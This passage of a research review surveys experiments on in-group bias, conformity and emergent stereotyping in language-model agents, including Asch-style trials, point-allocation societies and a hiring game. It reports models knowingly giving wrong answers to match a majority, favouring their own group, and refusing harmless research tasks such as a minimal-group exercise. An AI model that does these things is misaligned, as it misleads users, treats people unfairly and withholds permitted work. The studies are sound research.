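*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested what happens when the prompt names the experiment, using several classic psychology experiments. Some prompts told the model which study it was taking part in, while others presented the same task as a routine exercise. Bose also wrote two versions of each task, one close to the textbook and one with the same structure but invented content.

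The clearest result comes from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant has to match the length of a line after several other people have given the same wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, followed the majority in 83.3% of the critical trials when the prompt named the study and in none when it did not. In some of the answers that followed the majority, it stated the correct line and then chose the wrong one to agree with the group. With invented symbols in place of lines, naming the study raised conformity from zero to 39.2%. None of these prompts gave the model a persona, and two Llama models stayed below 1% under the same conditions. When the prompt named the study and described the model as warm and cooperative, the larger Llama model followed the majority in 46.2% of trials with lines and 3.8% with invented symbols.

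So for at least one model, naming the experiment can produce the textbook effect where there was none. Bose notes that the name may also work as a hint about what to do, since "conformity experiment" is practically an instruction to conform. Even without the name, a model might recognise the experiment, because the textbook version of Bose's minimal group task uses Tajfel's own Klee and Kandinsky groups.

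In the minimal group task, Bose reports modest favouritism when the prompt named the study. Without a persona or with an agreeable one, the scores were between 0.215 and 0.248 for the Klee and Kandinsky groups, and between 0.134 and 0.146 for invented groups formed by coin toss. A score of 0.215 corresponds to a split of about 6.1 to 3.9 out of ten. Higher scores for the famous groups are what we would expect if the model recognised them. But Bose gives no scores for prompts that did not name the study, so the paper does not show whether naming it increased favouritism. The model also often declined to take part, which further weakens the comparison.

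### Refusals

Sometimes gpt-oss-120B replied that it was sorry but could not comply. Bose counted these refusals in each condition, with 160 responses per condition:

| Groups | Study named in the prompt? | No persona | Agreeable persona | Sceptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | No | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Klee and Kandinsky | Yes | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented, by coin toss | No | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
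| Invented, by coin toss | Yes | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Without a persona, naming the study raised the refusal rate by about nine percentage points for the Klee and Kandinsky groups and lowered it by about the same amount for the invented ones. Bose suggests that, for the invented groups, the name makes it clear that the task is a harmless exercise and not real discrimination. That may be right, but it does not explain why naming the study had the opposite effect for the Klee and Kandinsky groups. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for either change if the 160 responses were independent, but many of them repeat the same items, so the uncertainty is larger.

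A persona had a much clearer effect. One sentence describing the model as warm and cooperative, or as sceptical and independent-minded, cut refusals to below 5% in every condition. Bose did not test a persona without personality traits, such as a bare name, so we don't know whether any assigned identity would do the same. If it would, the schoolchild roles in Wang's experiment may have made those agents more willing to take part than the same model as an ordinary assistant.

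Excluding refusals and averaging the remaining responses can change the favouritism score even when the model's preferences stay the same. For example, a model that always answered might split ten points 7 to 3 in favour of its own group in 50 of 100 trials and evenly in the other 50, for a score of 0.20. If it refused 24 of the trials in which it would have favoured its group, the average over the remaining 76 would be 0.14. If it instead refused 24 of the trials in which it would have split the points evenly, the average would be 0.26.

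Readers cannot tell from the remaining answers which kind of trial the model refused. Suppose 24% of responses are missing and the rest score 0.22. The full score would be 0.41 if the model had given everything to its own group in the missing trials, and −0.07 if it had given everything to the other group. Both extremes are unlikely, but missing responses could still hide a real difference between two conditions or create a false one. The risk is greatest when the conditions have different refusal rates, as Bose's do.

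For this reason, Bose treats the refusals as the main finding of the minimal group test and the favouritism score as secondary. Researchers could also report a second score that counts every refusal as an even split, which would be about 0.17 instead of 0.22. Both approaches require detecting the refusals. Bose's software initially filed them as unreadable answers because it searched for phrases with straight apostrophes and the model had written curly ones.

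### Giving at no cost

A model that does take part usually loses nothing by giving points to its own group. Wang's agents divided points between two other students and could keep none, just as the boys in Bristol could not pay themselves. Leng and Yuan's games are a partial exception, since GPT-4 had to give up points of its own in most of them, but those points were only numbers in a prompt. In games without groups, Leng and Yuan changed the stated value of 100 points from one cent to as much as $10,000, and the choices of the three models they tested hardly changed. An agent that cannot keep any points can send them all to its own group and be no worse off. Chen found that the label effect shrinks sharply once agents can keep the points for themselves.

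## What changes when giving has a cost and agents share a past

Agents that work together for weeks would have records of how the others had treated them, and helping another agent would often take time or resources. The one-off tests leave out both. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, gave agents a shared past by letting them interact over 500 turns.

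### Five hundred turns

Each simulation had 20 agents, ten labelled Kappa and ten labelled Tilon. The instructions described a social setting without mentioning groups or competition. On each turn, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and picked one of six actions. Its trust in the partner started at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each action changed it by a fixed amount:

| Action | Change in trust |
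|---|---|
| Cooperate | +0.20 |
| Compliment | +0.15 |
| Offer an alliance | +0.10 |
| Acknowledge neutrally | 0 |
| Gossip about a third agent | −0.05 |
| Criticise | −0.15 |

Cooperation, compliments and alliance offers also raised the partner's trust in the agent. Each prompt listed the agent's current trust in all 19 others, so past dealings could influence the next choice.

Lee ran six small open models under three conditions, 20 times each. The prompt either hid the partner's label, showed it, or showed it under scarcity, which meant that an agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. The main measure is action homophily, H:

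H = average change in trust after meeting the agent's own group − average change in trust after meeting the other group

For example, when Qwen3 could see the labels, it complimented its own group 14.6 percentage points more often than the other group and cooperated with it 15.8 points more often. A compliment adds 0.15 to trust and cooperation adds 0.20, so the combined effect is 0.146 × 0.15 + 0.158 × 0.20, or about 0.054, which matches the value Lee reports.

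Lee also measured the trust gap after 500 turns, which is an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other:

| Model | H, labels visible | Trust gap, labels hidden | Trust gap, labels visible | Trust gap, scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.054 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.021 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.022 | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
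| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.018 | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.011 | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

All six models showed the gap when the labels were visible, and none did when they were hidden. In one run, a Qwen3 agent in the Kappa group met two agents on consecutive turns and trusted them equally, at 0.50, but it greeted the Tilon agent neutrally and complimented the fellow Kappa. Qwen3 sometimes explained its reserve by writing that the two agents came "from rival groups", although the prompt never mentioned a rivalry.

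The agents mostly withheld warmth from the outgroup and rarely attacked it. In Falcon, average trust in the outgroup was 0.624 when labels were visible. Average trust in the ingroup was 0.670, about the same as the overall average when labels were hidden (0.671). No model criticised or gossiped more when it could see the labels. Lee points out that developers who counted only hostile actions would therefore miss the bias. To find it, they would have to check who received each kind of action.

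The size of the trust gap depends partly on Lee's rules. In a separate simulation without language models, each extra percentage point of compliments to the ingroup added about 0.012 to the final gap. About half of that came from the rule that a compliment raises trust on both sides. The differences in how often agents complimented or helped each group are therefore better evidence about the models than the final gaps. Repeating the labels also strengthened the effect. The prompt normally showed up to 21 labels per turn, and when Lee cut this to two, 34% to 80% of the effect remained.

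The average bias was smaller under scarcity in all six models. Realistic conflict theory would predict the opposite, but this is a weak test of it because each agent had its own allowance, so the groups were not competing. The limit also applied to two of the actions that agents could use to favour their group.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, set teams of agents against each other in tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In two of three small models, agents cooperated most when they competed as teams and also played repeatedly against everyone, including their teammates. However, the researchers prompted agents to maximise their group's score in the team conditions and only their own score in the condition without teams, which may explain part of the difference.

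We cannot tell from Lee's results how much of the bias came from the label and how much from the agents' shared past, because agents that saw labels also saw trust scores that earlier favouritism had shaped. Agents also gave up nothing by being kind to their ingroup, except under scarcity.

### Separating the label from the history

Chen built an experiment to separate these influences and ran it on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent kept a log that showed what it had given and received and which group everyone belonged to. By the end, each log held about 30 entries.

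Each agent then made a series of decisions, with no memory of the previous ones. Chen changed one thing at a time, such as whether the prompt included the log or showed the group labels. In the free version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points. In the costly version, it could keep any points it didn't give away.

Chen scores favouritism as the ingroup recipient's points minus the outgroup recipient's, and calculates two effects from it:

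Label effect = favouritism with labels but no history − favouritism with neither

History effect = favouritism with labels and history − favouritism with labels but no history

The results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra show how much the cost matters:

| | Giving is free | Giving has a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label effect | 9.57 | 2.25 |
| History effect | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Sum of the two | 10.00 | 10.00 |

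When giving was free, the group label alone led terra to give nearly everything to its own group. When terra could keep the points, the effect of the label fell by about three quarters and the effect of shared history became much larger.

The sums help to explain the small history effect in the free version. An agent with no labels and no history cannot tell which recipient belongs to its group, so its favouritism should be close to zero. A sum of 10 therefore means that terra, with both labels and a history, gave all ten points to its own group. The label accounted for 9.57 points of favouritism, which left room for only 0.43 more. The two effects also add up to about 10 in five other OpenAI models when giving is free. In all these models, a small history effect mostly reflects the 10-point maximum, and history may matter more than the number suggests.

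In the costly version without a history, agents in most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, which limited how much they could favour anyone. An agent that keeps six points, for example, cannot favour anyone by more than four. Part of the drop in the label effect may therefore come from smaller gifts rather than fairer ones. In one test of the prompt, agents kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6. The other six points were therefore split roughly 4.3 to 1.7, although Chen describes them as divided almost evenly. With a history, agents in most models kept at most 2.8 points, so they had more to divide unequally.

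The wording of the free version also seems to encourage favouritism. Its prompt included a sentence saying that agents would receive nothing either way. When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of decisions that gave all ten points to one recipient fell from more than half to 25%. The share fell to zero when agents could keep points. Chen suggests that a free choice encourages a model to act out its group membership.

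The pattern holds for most of the models. Twelve OpenAI models had a label effect of more than three points when giving was free, and the median fell from about 6 to about 2 when giving had a cost. With a cost, the history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 models, and between about 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of them. The history effect also grew with experience. Terra's was close to its maximum after two rounds, while those of gpt-4.1 and several others were still changing after ten.

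Agents' history also affected how they treated strangers. Chen introduced two newcomers, one with each label, who had not dealt with anyone. In gpt-4.1-mini, the history effect towards the newcomers was 3.49 points, nearly as large as the 3.77 towards familiar agents.

The label may still matter more than its small effect in the costly version suggests. Agents in these societies saw groups favour their own members because the agents themselves had started doing so, probably in response to the labels. A weak initial preference could therefore have created the history of favouritism that later strengthened it.

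### What agents do with a scripted past

To find out which features of the history produce favouritism, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with invented scripts. Some scripts showed one of three patterns: each group favoured itself, everyone split points evenly, or the agent's own group favoured the other group. In another script, both groups favoured themselves, but the ingroup recipient had been stingy to the agent and the outgroup recipient had been generous. The table gives favouritism in the costly version, with labels hidden and the recipients identified by their usual names. Negative numbers mean the agent favoured the outgroup recipient.

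| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After an even history, favouritism was below 1.6 points in every model. After a history in which the agent's own group favoured the other group, all 18 models also favoured the other group, though gpt-4.1-nano did so by less than a point. This reversal suggests that the models don't have a fixed preference for the ingroup.

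When the group's behaviour conflicted with an individual's record, 11 of the OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider. The four smallest, including gpt-4.1-mini, favoured the stingy member of their own group. Showing the labels shifted some models back towards their own group. For example, gpt-4.1 went from favouring the outsider by 1.6 points to favouring the insider by 0.5.

Favouritism can survive when a researcher hides the group labels because the agents' logs still record which named agents belonged to which group, so it need not be a sign of lasting group bias. In a further control, Chen gave the recipients new names and left the log unchanged. With labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, and from 6.58 to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5. With labels visible, new names made little difference in most models. An agent apparently needs either a familiar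 name or a group label to connect a recipient with the history in the log.

### Models that start out even-handed

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no label effect, whether giving was free or costly. They also showed almost no history effect after real rounds. Astra split its points equally in 590 of 592 replies in these societies.

This even-handedness seems to depend partly on what other agents have done. Every agent in an Astra society was an Astra agent, so all of them started with even splits and then saw only even splits. After a scripted history in which groups favoured themselves, Astra favoured its own group by 5.61 points. The figure was 4.96 when the script contained only other agents' choices, and 0.23 when it contained only Astra's own past choices.

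Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly, but Opus 5.5 did not. Opus favoured outsiders by 3.23 points after seeing its own group do so, but favoured its own group by only 0.83 after seeing groups favour themselves. It may have learned some reluctance to favour its own side, although Chen's experiment cannot show why. These models are among the most recent in any of the group studies, and their results suggest that testing a model among copies of itself may not predict how it behaves among biased agents.

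### Conformity or group identity?

Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have seen, extend it to strangers based on their group label, and override it when they know enough about an individual. This explanation doesn't require the agents to be attached to a group, and the reversal under scripted histories is the best evidence for it.

Chen also tested the idea in new situations. In one, two members of an agent's own group robbed and excluded it for five rounds while the others went along. The agent then became much less generous to its group. A public reprimand from the rest of the group restored more favouritism than an apology or returning the points. In terra, favouritism at round 30 was 2.3 points without repair, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. This fits conformity, because a reprimand shows what the group approves of. But someone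 who identified with the group might well react the same way.

The results from agents that changed groups are harder to explain by attachment. When they chose between two strangers, agents from 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the one with their new label. Terra's agents did so by 9.8 points, even though most of them still said they preferred their old group.

Other results look more like identity. Agents reported less pride in their group after a member cheated, and in most models nearly all agents gave up a point to disavow the cheater. They also rarely accepted a free offer to join a richer group. But a model can reproduce what people say about pride and loyalty without having either. The agents also usually explained refusing to switch by saying their group had treated them well.

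Chen's scripts do not fully exclude a rival explanation, that agents repay those who were generous to them. When the agent's own group favours the other group, its members also give the agent less, so an agent that simply repaid each individual would favour outsiders. It would favour insiders when the groups favoured themselves. For terra, how the recipient had treated the agent predicts the direction of the result in every script, including the one with the generous outsider.

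Repayment cannot fully explain the favouritism, because agents also favour strangers who have given them nothing. Terra also favoured its group by 6.33 points when the script contained only Terra's own past choices. Astra was almost unaffected by its own past choices, and the scripts cannot be used to tell whether it was copying or repaying. The evidence against a fixed preference for the ingroup is stronger than the evidence that conformity alone explains the bias.

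People may conform because they think others know better or because they want others to accept them. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) separated these motives with a question that has no correct answer, such as whether a group should display an apple or a banana. The researchers gave a model a private preference and told it that several colleagues preferred the other option. Conformity rose in four of six models when the vote was public, and in five when the vote would affect a later evaluation. This suggests that models can act as if acceptance matters to them. Chen did not vary whether other agents would see a decision, so the experiment does not show whether such pressure contributed. If it did, conformity and group identity would be harder to tell apart, because wanting a group's acceptance is part of belonging to it.

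Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that a social norm requires members who can reward or punish one another. In their view, a model that follows scripted peers, which are lines of text that cannot react, is reproducing a human habit from its training data. They call this an emulated regularity. By this standard, Chen's live societies could develop a norm, but the scripted ones show only that the models are ready to follow one.

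Models may also resist some majorities. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models readily adopted an answer close to their own, but almost never one far from it. Doubling the number of peers from five to ten often made little difference. Astra moved far from its usual answer, from even splits to strong favouritism, so conformity may work differently when models divide points, or repayment may have added to the shift.

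### Labels in games with a shared goal

A label can also divide agents when the division harms all of them. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, mixed agents running on up to five families of open models, such as Qwen and Gemma. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In another, they had to agree on whom to remove. No agent gained from supporting another of the same family, and they all failed if they could not agree.

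When agents could see family labels, they agreed more with those who shared their own and clustered by family. Del Giudice and colleagues scored how closely the clusters matched the labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. In the election game, the scores were 0.24 to 0.53 with true labels and 0.02 to 0.08 without labels. False family names and arbitrary colours also divided the agents. Across the two games, visible labels reduced the success rate from 96% to 81%.

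Agents in these games lost out when the whole group failed, but none gave up points by siding with its own label. The result may therefore not conflict with Chen's finding that labels do little when favouritism leaves an agent worse off. The games also lasted many rounds, so the agents built up a history. They may have used labels just to decide whose vote to follow when they had no other reason to prefer a candidate. Hiding model names from the agents is sound advice in any case, and developers can still keep the names in their own records.

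### How far Chen's results extend

Prompt wording affects the results, especially in smaller models. When Chen rewrote the costly task in plain prose, the history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 in gpt-4.1-mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 in gpt-4o. The effect stayed above two points under all four wordings in the nine stronger models that showed it. The claim that history drives favouritism is therefore much better supported for those nine models than for language models in general.

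Each condition included only four to eight societies. Chen rightly counts each society as one observation, because its agents share a history. With so few observations, a seven-point difference is still convincing, but a half-point difference may not be.

Ceiling effects also limit the results. Once they had a history, several of the stronger models gave their own group every point they did not keep, so the experiment could not show whether anything would increase their favouritism further. The models with room to change were mostly the older ones, which were also the most sensitive to wording. Chen did not test the most capable Claude model, and 15 of the 18 models came from one company.

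### Threat and open hostility

None of these experiments told agents that the other group was dangerous, but *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) did. Its 25 agents, split into two arbitrary groups, moved around a virtual town, talked and made plans for three simulated days. The researchers repeatedly inserted statements into each agent's perceptions and memory. Some said that the agent felt the other group threatened its safety and resources (a realistic threat), and others that it felt the group threatened its values and traditions (a symbolic threat). The researchers ran each of the four combinations ten times, including one in which the statements denied both threats.

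They then used a regression model to predict how often agents acted with hostility towards the other group. A positive coefficient means more hostility:

| Factor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Realistic threat | 0.33 |
| Symbolic threat | 0.16 |
| Both threats together (interaction) | −0.15 |
| Friendly or neutral contact in the previous hour | −0.46 |

Adding a threat to values (symbolic threat) made little difference to hostility when agents already faced a threat to their safety (realistic threat). Nearly all of symbolic threat's effect on hostility came through an increase in the agents' stated preference for their own group, whereas realistic threat also had a direct effect. The contact result is weaker evidence because the researchers did not control which agents met, and agents that were already less hostile may have had more peaceful encounters.

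The experiment shows how agents behave after a prompt tells them that they feel threatened, but not whether two arbitrary groups would come to fear each other unprompted. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version from September 2026, reviewed 576 studies of simulated societies and found that about half of the prompts imposed constraints that settled the result in advance. Telling agents that they feel threatened is a reasonable way to study the consequences of threat, but some hostility may come from the model playing the role it was given.

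The choice of model also limits the conclusion. Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral Small because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed hostility or refused to produce it in early tests. An assistant with stronger safety training than Mistral Small might show no open hostility under the same threats.

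## Prejudices that models form from random feedback

In the tests so far, the model either belonged to a group or wrote as though it did. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models hire people from four invented groups, belong to none of them, and learn after each choice whether the hire succeeded. Chen's history effect came from records of how groups had actually treated each other, but here the groups are identical, so their hiring records differ only by chance.

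A bias that arises here is like a stereotype that the model forms on its own and then acts on. It cannot be ingroup favouritism, because there is no ingroup.

### The hiring game

The model plays a hiring consultant to the mayor of the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four ancestral villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job opens and one person from each village applies. The model picks one, learns whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. The prompt instructs it to make as many good hires as possible.

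Twenty jobs fall into four classes, based on how warm and how competent people think the workers are. Doctors rank high on both and janitors low on both. Lawyers rank high only on competence, and childcare aides only on warmth.

The model is not given the success rate, which is 90% for every applicant in every job. Any way of choosing therefore produces about 36 good hires out of 40. A model that hires at random does as well, on average, as one that sends every Tufa to medicine and every Weki to cleaning.

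### How an early success locks in a choice

Anyone who chooses repeatedly among uncertain options faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Trying a new option (exploration) provides information but may waste a turn, while repeating one that has worked (exploitation) is safer but reveals nothing about the others.

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, show how this can produce a stereotype. They simulated a simpler game without job classes, in which a player asks members of the four groups for help. The simulated player starts with no opinion and estimates each group's success rate as

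(successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

| Experience with a group | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| One success | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Two successes | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| One success, one failure | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| One failure | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Suppose the player happens to ask a Tufa first and gets help. Its estimate for the Tufa rises to 0.67 while the other three stay at 0.50, so it will probably ask a Tufa again. That request has a 90% chance of success, and success would raise the estimate to 0.75. The player then has fewer and fewer chances to learn that the other groups are just as helpful. After nine successes and one failure with the Tufa, its estimate for them is 0.83, which is nearly right, but its estimate for any group it has never asked is still 0.50, which is far too low.

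The player chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a random value for each group from the range its record makes plausible, then picks the group with the highest draw. Groups with little record have a wide range, so the player still picks them occasionally, even when another group has a higher estimate. Even so, over 50 simulated games of 40 rounds, the player dealt mostly with one group and rated it above the rest. Its estimates were more accurate when it chose groups at random. When the groups really differed, with success rates from 10% to 90%, the player using Thompson sampling found the best group and judged most of the others about right.

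So the method is sensible, and the player loses nothing by using it when all the groups are equally good, but it harms the neglected groups. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in two online experiments with 2,404 adults. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske later built the hiring game to test whether people would also sort groups into different kinds of job. Participants did so, and afterwards rated some groups as more competent or more caring than others.

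### Measuring the sorting

Wu and colleagues measure the sorting with a stratification index, which is based on entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of choices is. If p is the share of a group's hires that fall in each job class, then

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p, summed over the four classes

stratification index = 2 − average entropy of the four groups

A group spread evenly over the four classes has p = 1/4 in each, so its entropy is 4 × (1/4 × 2) = 2 and it scores 0. A group entirely in one class has an entropy of 0 and scores 2. A group split equally between two classes scores 1. The researchers average the result over 30 games for each model and type of prompt.

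Even fair random hiring scores above 0, because each group gets only about ten jobs and chance spreads them unevenly across the four classes. A group with four, three, two and one hires in those classes scores 0.15. Fair random hiring scored 0.25 on average, and 200 people who had played the game scored 0.84.

To give a sense of scale, the last column of the table shows what share of a group's hiring would have to fall in one class to produce each score, if the rest were spread evenly over the other three.

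| Who did the hiring | Stratification index | Equivalent share in one job class |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 | 78% |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Most of their scores differ greatly from the human score, but Qwen's cannot be distinguished from it.

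The index measures sorting, so it can miss exclusion. A model that hired a Tufa for every job would show no stratification, because the Tufa would be spread evenly over the four classes, even though the model hired no one from the other three groups. A second measure, of how much the groups' jobs differ from one another, was also higher for the models than for people (0.69 against 0.56).

### Luck or names?

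The pattern of which groups got which jobs mostly changed from game to game, as it should if luck produced it. Wu and colleagues compared these patterns across games on a scale where 0 means an identical pattern every time. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. If the models had matched certain jobs to names by their sound, the same groups would have ended up in the same jobs in every game.

Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception when it answered directly, with a score of only 0.30. A second check supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave the models single vacancies with no earlier rounds, pooled 400 choices for each model and type of prompt, and found stratification between 0.03 and 0.23. Random hiring would produce only about 0.02 in 400 choices, so several models seem to have had mild preferences from the start. The researchers treat the scores as evidence of no prior preference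 because they are below 0.25, but that is the level random hiring produces in 40 choices. Sonnet 4 answering directly again had the highest figure, 0.23, so its extreme score in the main game is weaker evidence of learning from luck. For most of the other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, luck remains the better explanation.

When the researchers replaced the villages with real groups ("White", "Black", "Hispanic" and "Asian") and used jobs that Americans stereotypically associate with each, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still sorted the groups heavily into different jobs (1.21 to 1.52). But the pattern now varied much less between games (0.14 to 0.30), because the models were mainly repeating stereotypes they already had.

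### Is it a prejudice?

A sceptic could say that the models did nothing wrong. They were told to collect points, no other strategy would have earned more, and they knew only each applicant's village. The minimal group experiments face a similar complaint. The main game also measured only whom the models hired, not what they believed about the groups.

Wu and colleagues tested the models' beliefs in a version where the groups differed. Each group was best at one class of job, with a 90% success rate, and had rates of 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. Always hiring the best group for the job would yield 36 good hires in 40, compared with 33 for hiring at random. After the last round, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed at a job from each class. The models named the best group 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the worst group 23.3% of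 the time.

Even someone who tried all the groups equally would score low after 40 rounds. Each class has only about ten openings in that time, so they would see two or three results for each group, too few to tell 90% from 85%. By a rough calculation, they would name the right group about a third of the time, rising to just under 40% after 80 rounds. The models, however, were no more accurate after 80 rounds (26.2%) than after 40, although the prompt had told them how many rounds to expect. This lack of improvement is better evidence that they failed to explore than the low score itself.

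### Why newer models did worse

Within every model family in the study, the newer or larger model showed more stratification in the hiring game. When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 4 had a stratification score more than eight times as high as that of the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Yet newer models do better on standard tests of bias such as BBQ, a set of questions about familiar social groups. Across the models, those with better BBQ scores tended to show more stratification.

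Each question in BBQ stands alone, so a model can do well by not relying on stereotypes from its training, whereas the hiring game gives the model a series of past results and a reason to use them. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models generalize more sharply from past outcomes. A weak model that ignores earlier results will hire more or less at random and look fair, while a stronger one hires a third Aima doctor because the last two succeeded. Generalizing from a few examples is useful in most tasks, but the results in this game are random, so there is no real pattern to learn.

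The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. They could, for example, have checked how strongly each model's next choice depended on its last result. Sonnet 4 differs from Haiku in size, training and price as well as age. It is safer to conclude that a good score on single questions is weak evidence of how a model will behave once it can learn from its own decisions.

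### What reduced the sorting

The researchers first tried changing how the models answered. Asking the models to reason in writing before each choice lowered most scores slightly, often by too little to rule out chance. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, had no clear effect on three of the four models and left the fourth, Qwen, at 0.91. Letting a model alternate between reasoning and using a tool, as many agents do, left GPT-4o at 1.11 and Gemini at 1.42.

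Changing the story did not help much either. The average was 1.13 when models placed refugees in Canadian cities and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to military camps, even though neither task used points.

Lower success rates reduced sorting in some cases. When only 10% of hires succeeded, a first attempt usually failed, so the models had more reason to try someone else. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 with written reasoning but still scored 1.23 when answering directly. GPT-4o, answering directly, sorted no more than random hiring would. But few employers would want a 10% success rate. When the researchers set each job's rate to GPT-4o's own estimate of the share of people who could do it, from 6% to 87%, its scores rose to 0.82 when answering directly and 0.60 with reasoning.

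In the refugee task they also gave the models something else to go on:

| Information added about each refugee | Average fall in stratification index |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that relevant information helps more than irrelevant information. That is true when features are given in pairs, but tattoo shape alone helped as much as age alone. Some of the benefit may come simply from giving the model other features to which it can attribute a success. This affects how far the results extend to real applicants, who have CVs, whereas the villagers of Toma City are described only by their village. Gemini and Claude still scored about 0.7 when age and education were included.

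The last set of remedies changed the instructions. The researchers asked the model to try to be fair, told it that it valued equality, or described the city as one that values diversity. These worked in some models and not in others, and Sonnet 4 refused to play after the message about its values. The fourth version added a bonus for variety. For each hire, the model earned an extra

1 ÷ (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in that class of job)

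A model earns a bonus of 1 point for the first Tufa it hires in a class, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. With ten openings in a class, giving them all to one group earns 2.9 bonus points, and spreading them as evenly as possible earns 6.7. Over all four classes that is 11.7 points against 26.7, a large difference compared with the 36 points a model can expect from good hires. With this bonus, almost every model sorted less than random hiring would, and less than people who played for the same bonus, and only Gemini remained biased.

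The bonus may have worked where appeals to fairness did not because it gave models points for trying neglected groups. The original game gave nothing extra for this, so a model that aimed only to maximize points had no reason to do it. But the bonus rewards variety whether or not the model learns anything, so the lower scores do not show that the models stopped believing the groups differed. In a version of the game where each group was truly suited to one class of job, the bonus led to fewer successful hires. An employer would therefore need to know whether the groups differed before deciding to use the bonus, and a model that explores too little cannot provide that information.

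In many cases, a simpler precaution is to start a new conversation for each task. The models' weights did not change during the game, so everything they had learned from it was in the text of the conversation. A hiring system that started afresh with each vacancy could not build up this kind of prejudice, although it also could not learn anything useful from past hires.

### Learning from pixels

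Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human prejudice, but a preference for one group can also form without it. The simulated player that used Thompson sampling was not trained on any text and still came to prefer one group. Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, found a related effect in agents that learn to see and act from scratch.

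Their agents use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network receives raw images, chooses actions and adjusts its connections to earn more reward. The network starts with no knowledge of groups and no built-in preference, and the researchers control everything it experiences. This lets them investigate an old dispute in psychology over whether evolution prepared people to favour their group or general learning is enough to explain it. Experiments on people cannot easily separate the two, because both shape every adult brain.

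The agents came to treat others differently according to colour, which was arbitrary. The bias arose because they had more experience with some colours than with others and learned through interaction to associate the familiar visual patterns with reward. It did not simply reflect the mix of colours they had met.

Enough good experiences with the other colour removed the bias, but Köster and colleagues found that unlearning it took longer than acquiring it. The hiring game suggests one possible reason, since an agent that avoids a group gathers little evidence that could correct its bias. The finding applies only indirectly to language models, because these agents changed their networks as they learned, while the models in the hiring game only read a growing transcript. A bias stored in a network's connections would remain after a conversation ended.

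Biases like these may also outlast the agents that first acquired them. Gelpí, Tang and colleagues studied this in agents trained by the same general method, in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2025).

### Groups without labels

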